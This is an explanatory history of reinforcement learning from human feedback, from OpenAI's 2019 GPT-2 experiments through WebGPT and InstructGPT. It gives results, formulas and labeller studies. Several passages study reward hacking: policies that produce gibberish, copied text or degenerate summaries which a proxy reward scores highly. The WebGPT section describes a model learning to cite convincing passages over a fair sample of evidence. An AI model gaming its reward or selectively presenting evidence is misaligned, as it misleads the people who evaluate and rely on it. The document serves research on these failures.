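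In a preliminary test, Ziegler's group replaced the human labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, so that the true reward was known, and trained a smaller GPT-2 to sound positive. Without the penalty, the model answered prompt after prompt with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" It gave this answer even to a prompt about whether a man had been on board an aircraft that exploded. The classifier rated such outputs 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus only made the gibberish more varied, because the bonus rewards unpredictable text whether or not it makes sense.

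The researchers also used this test to compare PPO with the best possible policy. They estimated that policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). After two million training episodes, PPO's reward was still clearly lower at the same KL divergence, but longer training removed most of the difference. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, a learned reward worked nearly as well as direct access to the classifier.

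Korbak's group went further and argued that the penalty, rather than maximising reward, explains why the method works. They reasoned that reinforcement learning without the penalty ruins the text, while other ways of approaching a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. (Direct preference optimisation, a later alternative to PPO, starts from the same formula.) More recent practice weakens their argument. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists several training recipes from 2026 with no reference penalty. Many such recipes use rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct, and these are much harder to exploit than a reward model.

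The penalty also doesn't correct a reward model's mistakes. It only limits how far the policy can exploit them, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it a "last-resort hedge". According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), later experiments found that, at the same KL divergence, an explicit penalty increased the reward model's score but not the true reward, so stopping the training early would have done as much good.

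### Positive and descriptive continuations

For the continuation tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough to fine-tune the model. The table gives the share of 1,024 book excerpts on which a majority of three labellers preferred the resulting model's continuation. *Offline* means that people judged only the starting model's outputs, before reinforcement learning began.

| 5,000 offline labels compared with | Positive | Descriptive |
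|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 88% | 86% |
| A model trained on the review classifier | 77% | – |
| 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
| 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. In the starting model's continuation, one of them asks to speak to an officer, while in the trained model's, the constable stands up and smiles, pleased to see them.

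Neither extra labels nor online collection made a noticeable difference. One likely reason is that GPT-2 could already distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text, so the reward model needed only a few examples to learn which to reward. The model trained on the review classifier did much worse, probably because positive customer reviews have little in common with happy scenes in novels.

Others had mixed success with the released code. Hugging Face closely reproduced the original learning curves on both continuation tasks. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes trying to improve folk tunes with about 7,400 ratings, collected between November 2019 and January 2020. The trained model won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons with the untrained one, and its reward model was easy to exploit. To make continuations end with a sentence, OpenAI's code also had a hand-written rule that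 gave a fixed score of −1 to any output with no full stop in the right place. Tunes in text notation rarely contain full stops, so every tune got −1 until the experimenter removed the rule.

### Summaries that copied the article

Summarization needed far more data. Ziegler's group used up to 60,000 choices and collected most of them online, from outputs the policy produced as it trained. The next table shows how often a majority of three labellers, again, preferred the model trained on 60,000 choices.

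| 60,000 online labels compared with | Reddit (TL;DR) | News |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| The human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones almost every time, but preferred the first three sentences of the article to both. This was because the model had learned to copy from the article. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the share of summary sentences that do not appear in the source text. The researchers also read the summaries of 30 articles from each dataset and counted how many made only statements the text supported.

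| | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 98.9% | 96.7% | – | – |
| Starting model | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then 60,000 labels | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 60,000 labels | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that wrote their own sentences often swapped names or merged separate facts into a false one, whereas copied sentences usually stay true. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and the starting model was accurate when it copied, so training reinforced copying. Thirty articles is a small sample, but the difference between 26 and 8 on Reddit is too large to be chance.

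The copying was somewhat selective. The model's summaries began with the first three words of the text 28% of the time on Reddit and 78% on news, but only 0.2% and 1.4% of the time when the text opened with a greeting or a headline-like label. The starting model also hardly ever copied such openings, so the selectivity is not evidence that the reward model had learned what makes a good summary.

People also preferred copies to human summaries, even though the researchers found the human references accurate on the whole and better than the copies at conveying the main message. Some of the Reddit references were bad because users had written them for fun. One reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The researchers concluded that labellers had been working quickly by a simple rule, "if the summary copies, then select it", because checking for copying takes much less time than checking facts.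 The reward model learned that rule, and the policy produced summaries that satisfied it. Since the same pool of labellers also judged the finished models, the 96% measures how well training matched their habits and is weak evidence of the summaries' quality.

A different model did best on ROUGE. On both datasets, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored highest of the models the team trained, and reinforcement learning alone scored lower than supervised fine-tuning alone.

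Hugging Face failed to reproduce the copying. Its one summarisation run took almost four days at $31 an hour, and the outputs became visibly worse as the reward rose.

### Labellers who disagreed

To check the labels, Scale AI gave one question in twenty to five people, and two of the researchers answered 100 of these questions for each of two tasks. The table shows how often two people picked the same one of four outputs.

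| | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

Even the researchers, who knew exactly what they wanted, agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. One summary may omit an important point while another contains a small mistake, and people weigh such faults differently. On Reddit summaries, the labellers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, which is consistent with the idea that they shared a shortcut. Ziegler's group suggested asking people to describe or correct a fault in a summary instead of comparing summaries, since two people may agree that a fault exists even if they disagree about which fault is worst.

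Online collection made label quality harder to control. The system retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, and it paused reinforcement learning whenever labels fell behind schedule. Labels for new outputs had to come back within about half an hour. Scale AI normally screened its workers with hidden test questions whose answers it knew, but those questions used outputs from the original model, so they began to look different from the real ones as the policy changed. By the time the company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on their choices. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy also stopped everything else.

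With 60,000 labels, online collection beat offline collection on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, but this benefit was uncertain because each result came from a single training run. In the same set of tests, the Reddit model with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000 on 60% of posts, so differences between runs were evidently large. The researchers planned to collect labels in large batches in future, training the policy against a frozen reward model between batches.

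### The reversed reward

One night, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, because a reversed R also pays the policy for moving away from natural language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty as well, which cancelled that part of the error. OpenAI never published the faulty code, as *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* notes, but its description fits an effective reward of

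$$-\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

The model was therefore learning to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative when judging positive continuations, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the prompt. When labellers marked this text down, the reward model gave it lower scores, which trained the policy to produce more of it.

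The researchers were asleep during the run, so they discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run when they notice something wrong, like the cord that lets any worker in Toyota's factories halt the production line.

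## Summaries, books and web answers trained from human feedback, 2020 to 2021

In September 2020, a larger OpenAI team that included six of the eight people behind the GPT-2 experiments returned to summarisation, the task that had gone worst. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) kept the reward model, PPO and the reference KL penalty, but changed most of the rest of the method.

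| Weakness in 2019 | Change in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Labellers rewarded copying, and nobody noticed in time | Researchers trained the labellers and kept checking that they agreed with them |
| Labels had to come back within about half an hour | Labellers worked through large batches between training runs |
| The model that copied most had no supervised fine-tuning | Every policy started from a model fine-tuned on human summaries |
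| On news, copying the opening sentences is hard to beat | Training used only Reddit posts, and news served as a test |
| The policy and the critic shared one network | Each had its own network |

### Batches, labellers and a separate critic

The models resembled GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers filtered the Reddit dataset down to 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, and fine-tuned the models to imitate those summaries. They chose to train on Reddit posts, where simple copying does poorly, rather than on the CNN and Daily Mail dataset, which *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* (Cao, 2021) describes as extractive.

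The team now collected labels in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had planned. In each round, labellers compared summaries from several sources, including the latest policy, the starting model and Reddit users. The team then trained a new reward model on all the labels so far, and a new policy on that reward model. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. In more than 8,000 of them, both summaries came from a policy trained on the previous reward model. Labellers could therefore still correct the newest behaviour, without having to keep up with a running program.

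Labellers now chose between two summaries instead of four. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. They earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed, so they had less reason to use a quick rule such as "prefer the copy". Researchers explained their own choices to new labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls and dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

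On comparisons of summaries from the smaller supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Random choices would give 50%. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. In 2019, researchers had agreed with one another far more often than with the labellers, so the training had closed that gap. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to spend its money on more comparisons. The researchers taught the labellers their own standard for a good summary, so agreement measures how closely the labellers followed that standard.

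When the policy and the critic share a network, the critic's early updates can damage what the policy learned in pretraining. Stiennon's group avoided this by giving the critic its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model. In a direct test, this earned clearly more reward than sharing a network. It also took more memory, because training now needed four large networks: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the frozen reference model. PPO made four passes over each batch and used a million summaries in all, with β, the weight of the reference KL penalty, at 0.05. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days.

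### Preferred to summaries by people and by larger models

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 70%. Labellers also gave 45% of its summaries the top overall score on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 23% of the human ones.

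The trained models' summaries were preferred partly because they were longer, which can let them cover more of a post. A statistical correction for length lowered the models' preference rates by about five points. Copying no longer explained the preference. By a measure based on pairs of adjacent words, 46% of the larger trained model's text matched the post, slightly less than the 49% for the supervised model of the same size.

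The comparison with supervised learning was still not quite fair. The supervised models had imitated summaries written by Reddit users, while thousands of hours of paid, monitored work had gone into the human judgments of which summary was better. Stiennon's group acknowledged that it could not afford to buy an equal amount of carefully written summaries as a baseline.

The models trained on Reddit also did well on news articles, which they had not been trained to summarise. The table gives labellers' average ratings, again on a scale of 1 to 7.

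| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The model trained with human feedback on Reddit posts summarized news almost as well as a model trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. As in 2019, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written reference summary. When the researchers investigated, they found that this preference was strong in 20 of 143 cases. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because an editor had written them for readers who had already seen the headline, and ten contained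 facts that were not in the article. Bad references had probably contributed to the odd result of 2019 too.

### Over-optimisation of the summary reward

The reward model was good but favoured long summaries too much. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time.

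Stiennon's group tested how far a policy could be trained against such a model before its summaries got worse. They trained a series of policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties, and had people compare each policy's summaries with the human references. With light training, people liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With further training, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell, and eventually higher scores from the reward model went with worse summaries.

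The most extreme policy ended up 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with 18 and 14 nats for the two main policies. Its summary of a post by a Reddit user who wanted to learn gymnastics at 28 began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and later included swearing and pleas for help. It used nearly the same words to summarize posts about a broken fridge and a tactless flatmate. The summaries still gave a rough idea of each post, unlike the pure gibberish from the GPT-2 test without a penalty, but no labeller would have chosen them.

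ROUGE, the older automatic score, was even less suitable as a target. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when it used the learned reward. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, but only about 50% of pairs from the models trained with human feedback, which is no better than chance.

The test of ROUGE used a method with no reinforcement learning at all. In *best-of-n* sampling, also called rejection sampling, the model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The distance this moves the policy has an exact formula. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the share of the original model's answers that score lower than a given one. Best-of-n makes that answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average of ln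 u for the winner of n draws is −1/n, so if no two answers tie,

$$D_{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.2 nats for n = 512. Stiennon's group found that best-of-n and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when their average reward was the same, although PPO moved further from the supervised model to reach that reward.

### Measuring the rise and fall

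Collecting enough human labels to map the whole curve was too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. The prompts and models came from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow written instructions.

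With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β, which is not the penalty coefficient, sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and returns to zero at 25 nats. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per question, while reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion, so it is hard to over-optimise best-of-n that far. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

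Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and smoother, slower declines. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy started out better and so gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's. In these experiments, a KL penalty also worked like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

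They distinguished two reasons for the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The first is random noise in the proxy, which means that selecting high-scoring answers partly selects those whose noise happened to be high. If the true reward has a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, an answer that scores 4 points above average has a true reward only 3 points above average, on average. This noise alone makes the proxy too optimistic, but the true reward still rises. When the true reward falls, the most likely cause is the second reason, that the policy reaches answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

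The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests why collecting labels in rounds should work. If people label the latest outputs and a new reward model replaces the old one k times during training, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. This assumes α and β are the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so this set-up excludes errors in the labels themselves. A reward model that matched the 2019 labellers perfectly would still have learned to reward copying.

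Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate rose and fell along the same kind of curve as in reinforcement learning. But a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result supports the general shape more than the exact formula.

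Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They assumed that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and proved that the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

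where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the most a policy can do is pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The average value of the best of many random draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once K passes that logarithm, moving further from the starting policy adds nothing to the possible gain, so the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

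To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they found the best gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, one based on ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The first two are too close to separate for that proxy, but √(ln M) fit better for the larger proxies with error-free labels. Returns diminish steeply on either curve. Under √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak gold score by only about 40%.

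The theory treats each answer's reward as independent of the others, but a reward model is useful because it can score answers that nobody has labelled, so it is a little surprising that the curve fits so well. Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealised version of KL-penalised training by reweighting stored answers, but they did not train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human labels.

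### Books, one passage at a time

Judging a summary of a novel normally requires reading the novel, whereas a labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by splitting the task. A program cuts the book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarises each one. The model then summarises groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covers the whole book. At every level, the labeller compares a summary only with the text the model was given, which may itself consist of summaries. Wu's group estimated that each label would have cost over 50 times as much if labellers had read the entire book. The method is a simple case of the recursive reward modelling that Leike's group proposed in 2018, because the model's lower-level summaries help people judge the higher-level ones.

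For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6 out of 7, as did some human summaries, but on average the model's summaries scored well below the human ones. They often read like lists of events. Splitting the book also removes context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model was given little more than that passage and described the request as a marriage proposal.

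Wu's group also added a baseline that had been too expensive in 2020, a model trained to imitate summaries written by trained labellers. The labellers summarised book passages and also compared summaries by a 6-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning with 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat imitation of 20,000 written summaries, so the advantage of human feedback over imitation did not come only from the poor quality of Reddit summaries. With half as much data of each kind, the two methods were about equal. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect as written summaries.

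### WebGPT and the best of 64 answers

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to open-ended questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-3 used a text-only web browser to search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, then wrote an answer that cited them. One purpose of the quotations was to let labellers check whether a source supported a claim without researching the question themselves.

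A pretrained model has not learned to use the browser's commands, so the researchers first trained it to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used it for both PPO training and best-of-64 sampling. People preferred the PPO-trained model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Best-of-64 sampling from the imitation model, with no further training, raised this to 68%. Combining PPO with best-of-64 sampling was hardly better than best-of-64 sampling alone.

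Nakano's group offered several explanations. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can evaluate what it found with hindsight. PPO needs careful tuning, and it makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. The reward model had also learned mainly from answers by imitation and best-of-n policies, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. Best-of-n is not always better than reinforcement learning. In Gao's later experiments, PPO eventually reached a higher gold score. Best-of-64 also requires browsing and writing 64 times for every question, while a PPO-trained model does so once, and Nakano's group found PPO useful when computing power for answering was scarce.

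Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, which would be hard to achieve by imitation alone. With the citations removed, they preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. But a model that earns reward when its cited sources convince a labeller can learn to pick convincing passages instead of a fair sample of the evidence. Nakano's group saw early signs of this in answers that accepted the question's assumptions.

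## InstructGPT, 2022

OpenAI's earlier models trained on human feedback each did one kind of task, such as summarising posts or answering questions with a web browser. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.

GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions because it had been trained only to predict the next token of web text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who co-led the team, gave the example of asking it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The new models, called InstructGPT, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. They had 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters. OpenAI announced them and released the paper on 27 January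 2022 (AIwire, 2022), then posted the paper to a preprint server on 4 March.

### Prompts and labellers

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try out its models. An early version of InstructGPT, trained only on human demonstrations, had been available there since January 2021, and a recurring notice told customers that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each user and made sure that no user's prompts appeared in both the training set and the test set. They did not use data from customers' finished products.

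Customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so labellers wrote prompts for the very first InstructGPT. They invented tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and made up prompts to fit the uses people had described when applying for access to GPT-3.

About 46% of customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions made up 12%, brainstorming 11% and chat 8%. Summarisation, the main subject of OpenAI's earlier work with human feedback, made up only 4%. More than 96% of the prompts were in English.

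OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and they had to write good answers to sensitive prompts. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. As in the 2020 summarisation project, researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room.

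The labelling instructions asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, but these aims can conflict. When labelling training data, labellers put helpfulness first, because Ouyang's group had not yet decided when a model should refuse a request. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the group described as what it really cared about.

### The three stages

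Training had the three stages that later became the standard description of RLHF. The table shows the number of training prompts in each.

| Stage | Prompts by labellers | Prompts by customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

**Supervised fine-tuning.** The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by labellers. The labellers also wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts, many of which were variations on one instruction with different worked examples. Training made 16 passes through the data. After the first pass, the models became worse at predicting answers they had not seen, but further passes still raised both their reward model scores and their human ratings, so the researchers used the reward model to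 choose which version to keep.

**The reward model.** For each prompt, a labeller rated every answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, so one reading of the prompt yields far more information than a single comparison. The reward model minimises

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

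where y_w is the preferred answer in a pair, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to every pair. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with 6.

However, the pairs from one prompt are not independent. If a labeller ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model trained on the same answer in up to eight updates and overfitted within a single pass over the data. They then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch, so that each answer contributed to only one update. This solved the overfitting. It also reduced computation, because the model had to score each of the nine answers only once to calculate the loss for all 36 pairs.

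Policies of all three sizes trained against a 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes predict preferences better, but its training was unstable. That was a particular problem because the critic in PPO starts as a copy of the reward model.

**PPO.** The policy received a customer's prompt, wrote one answer and got one score, minus the usual penalty at each token for drifting from the supervised model (with coefficient β = 0.02). Each run produced 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt. PPO took them in batches of 512, split each batch into eight minibatches and made one gradient step on each, so it used each answer only once, as in OpenAI Five. The clipping range was again 0.2.

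The second and third stages can be repeated, with people ranking the newest policy's answers each time. In practice, most comparisons were between answers from supervised models, and only some used answers from policies trained with PPO.

### The pretraining mix

PPO made the models worse at some standard academic tests. Ouyang's group called this an *alignment tax*, a loss of ability that comes with training a model to do what users want, and worried that developers would avoid any method with a high tax. It tried to repair the loss by continuing some of GPT-3's original training alongside PPO:

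$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\ln \pi(x)\right]$$

The first part is the reward from PPO. The second part is larger when the policy gives a high probability to ordinary web text, and γ, set to 27.8, controls its weight. The researchers called this version PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to it. For every answer the policy wrote, it also trained on eight pieces of web text, which doubled the training time.

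The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt. HellaSwag tests common sense, SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and the last row is the BLEU score for translation from French to English.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
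| Translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing pretraining gradients into the PPO updates, a variant called PPO-ptx, recovered most of what PPO had lost on SQuAD and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It recovered very little on DROP, but PPO was not the main cause of that decline, most of which had already appeared in the supervised model. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the gap on DROP almost closed, with PPO-ptx scoring 33.3 and GPT-3 35.3.

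A stronger reference KL penalty was not a substitute for the pretraining mix. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised β to 2, a hundred times the normal value, and used the original GPT-3 as the reference. The reward fell sharply and the test scores still did not recover, probably because the penalty only compares the two models on answers to customers' prompts and so does little to preserve abilities that those prompts rarely require. The penalty was still necessary alongside the pretraining mix, since people rated models trained with a β of 0 or 2 poorly and liked those with a β of 0.01 to 0.02 best.

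### Results on customers' prompts

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). To make the comparison fairer, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text, with examples, that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 was given the best of these texts.

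The best-known result is that people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers measured this by how often each model's answers beat those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. The result held even when GPT-3 was given the introduction. It applies to following customers' instructions, not general ability, since the small model scored far below the large GPT-3 on all four tests in the table above. The small model was also trained against a reward model more than four times its size.

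These prompts favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for an earlier version of it. The researchers therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%, each plus or minus 4 percentage points. Academic collections consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of customers' prompts.

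InstructGPT beat the supervised model of the same size 73.4% of the time, within 2 points, so the later stages, including PPO, clearly added something. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough split of the improvement. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a score difference of about 1.7, and its 73.4% win rate over the supervised model corresponds to about 1.0. That leaves 0.7 for supervised fine-tuning, or about two fifths of the total.

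This estimate assumes that all the judgements fit one scale, and they don't quite. The FLAN model beat the supervised model 29.8% of the time, so the same arithmetic predicts that InstructGPT would beat FLAN 87% of the time, but the actual figure was 78%. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore deserve more than two fifths of the credit. The comparison also doesn't hold the labellers' effort equal, which the experiment with book summaries had tried to do. Labellers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to 33,000 others, and nobody tested what they would have achieved by spending the same effort entirely on writing.

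Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. The supervised model took 4.9. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' prompts, this kind of training was more cost-effective than building larger models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that this small amount of extra training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting.

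InstructGPT could also follow some kinds of instructions that were rare in its fine-tuning data. It answered questions about computer code and wrote a story in French about a time-travelling frog, whereas GPT-3 responded to the same story request with more story prompts. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often InstructGPT followed such instructions. When they asked for the frog story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English.

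### Truth, toxicity and bias

On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The supervised models did so less often than the models trained with PPO, so PPO does not account for the improvement.

The results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, were less certain. An automatic grader judged 25% of GPT-3's answers and 69% of InstructGPT's to be both true and informative. Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, two of the creators of TruthfulQA, pointed out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains from PPO. When people graded the answers, the improvement was small but statistically significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In the March version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that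 InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, they wrote only that it gave such answers more often.

To measure toxicity, the researchers asked the models to complete sentences, many of which began offensively. An automatic service scored each completion from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more toxic text. The table shows the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

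| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

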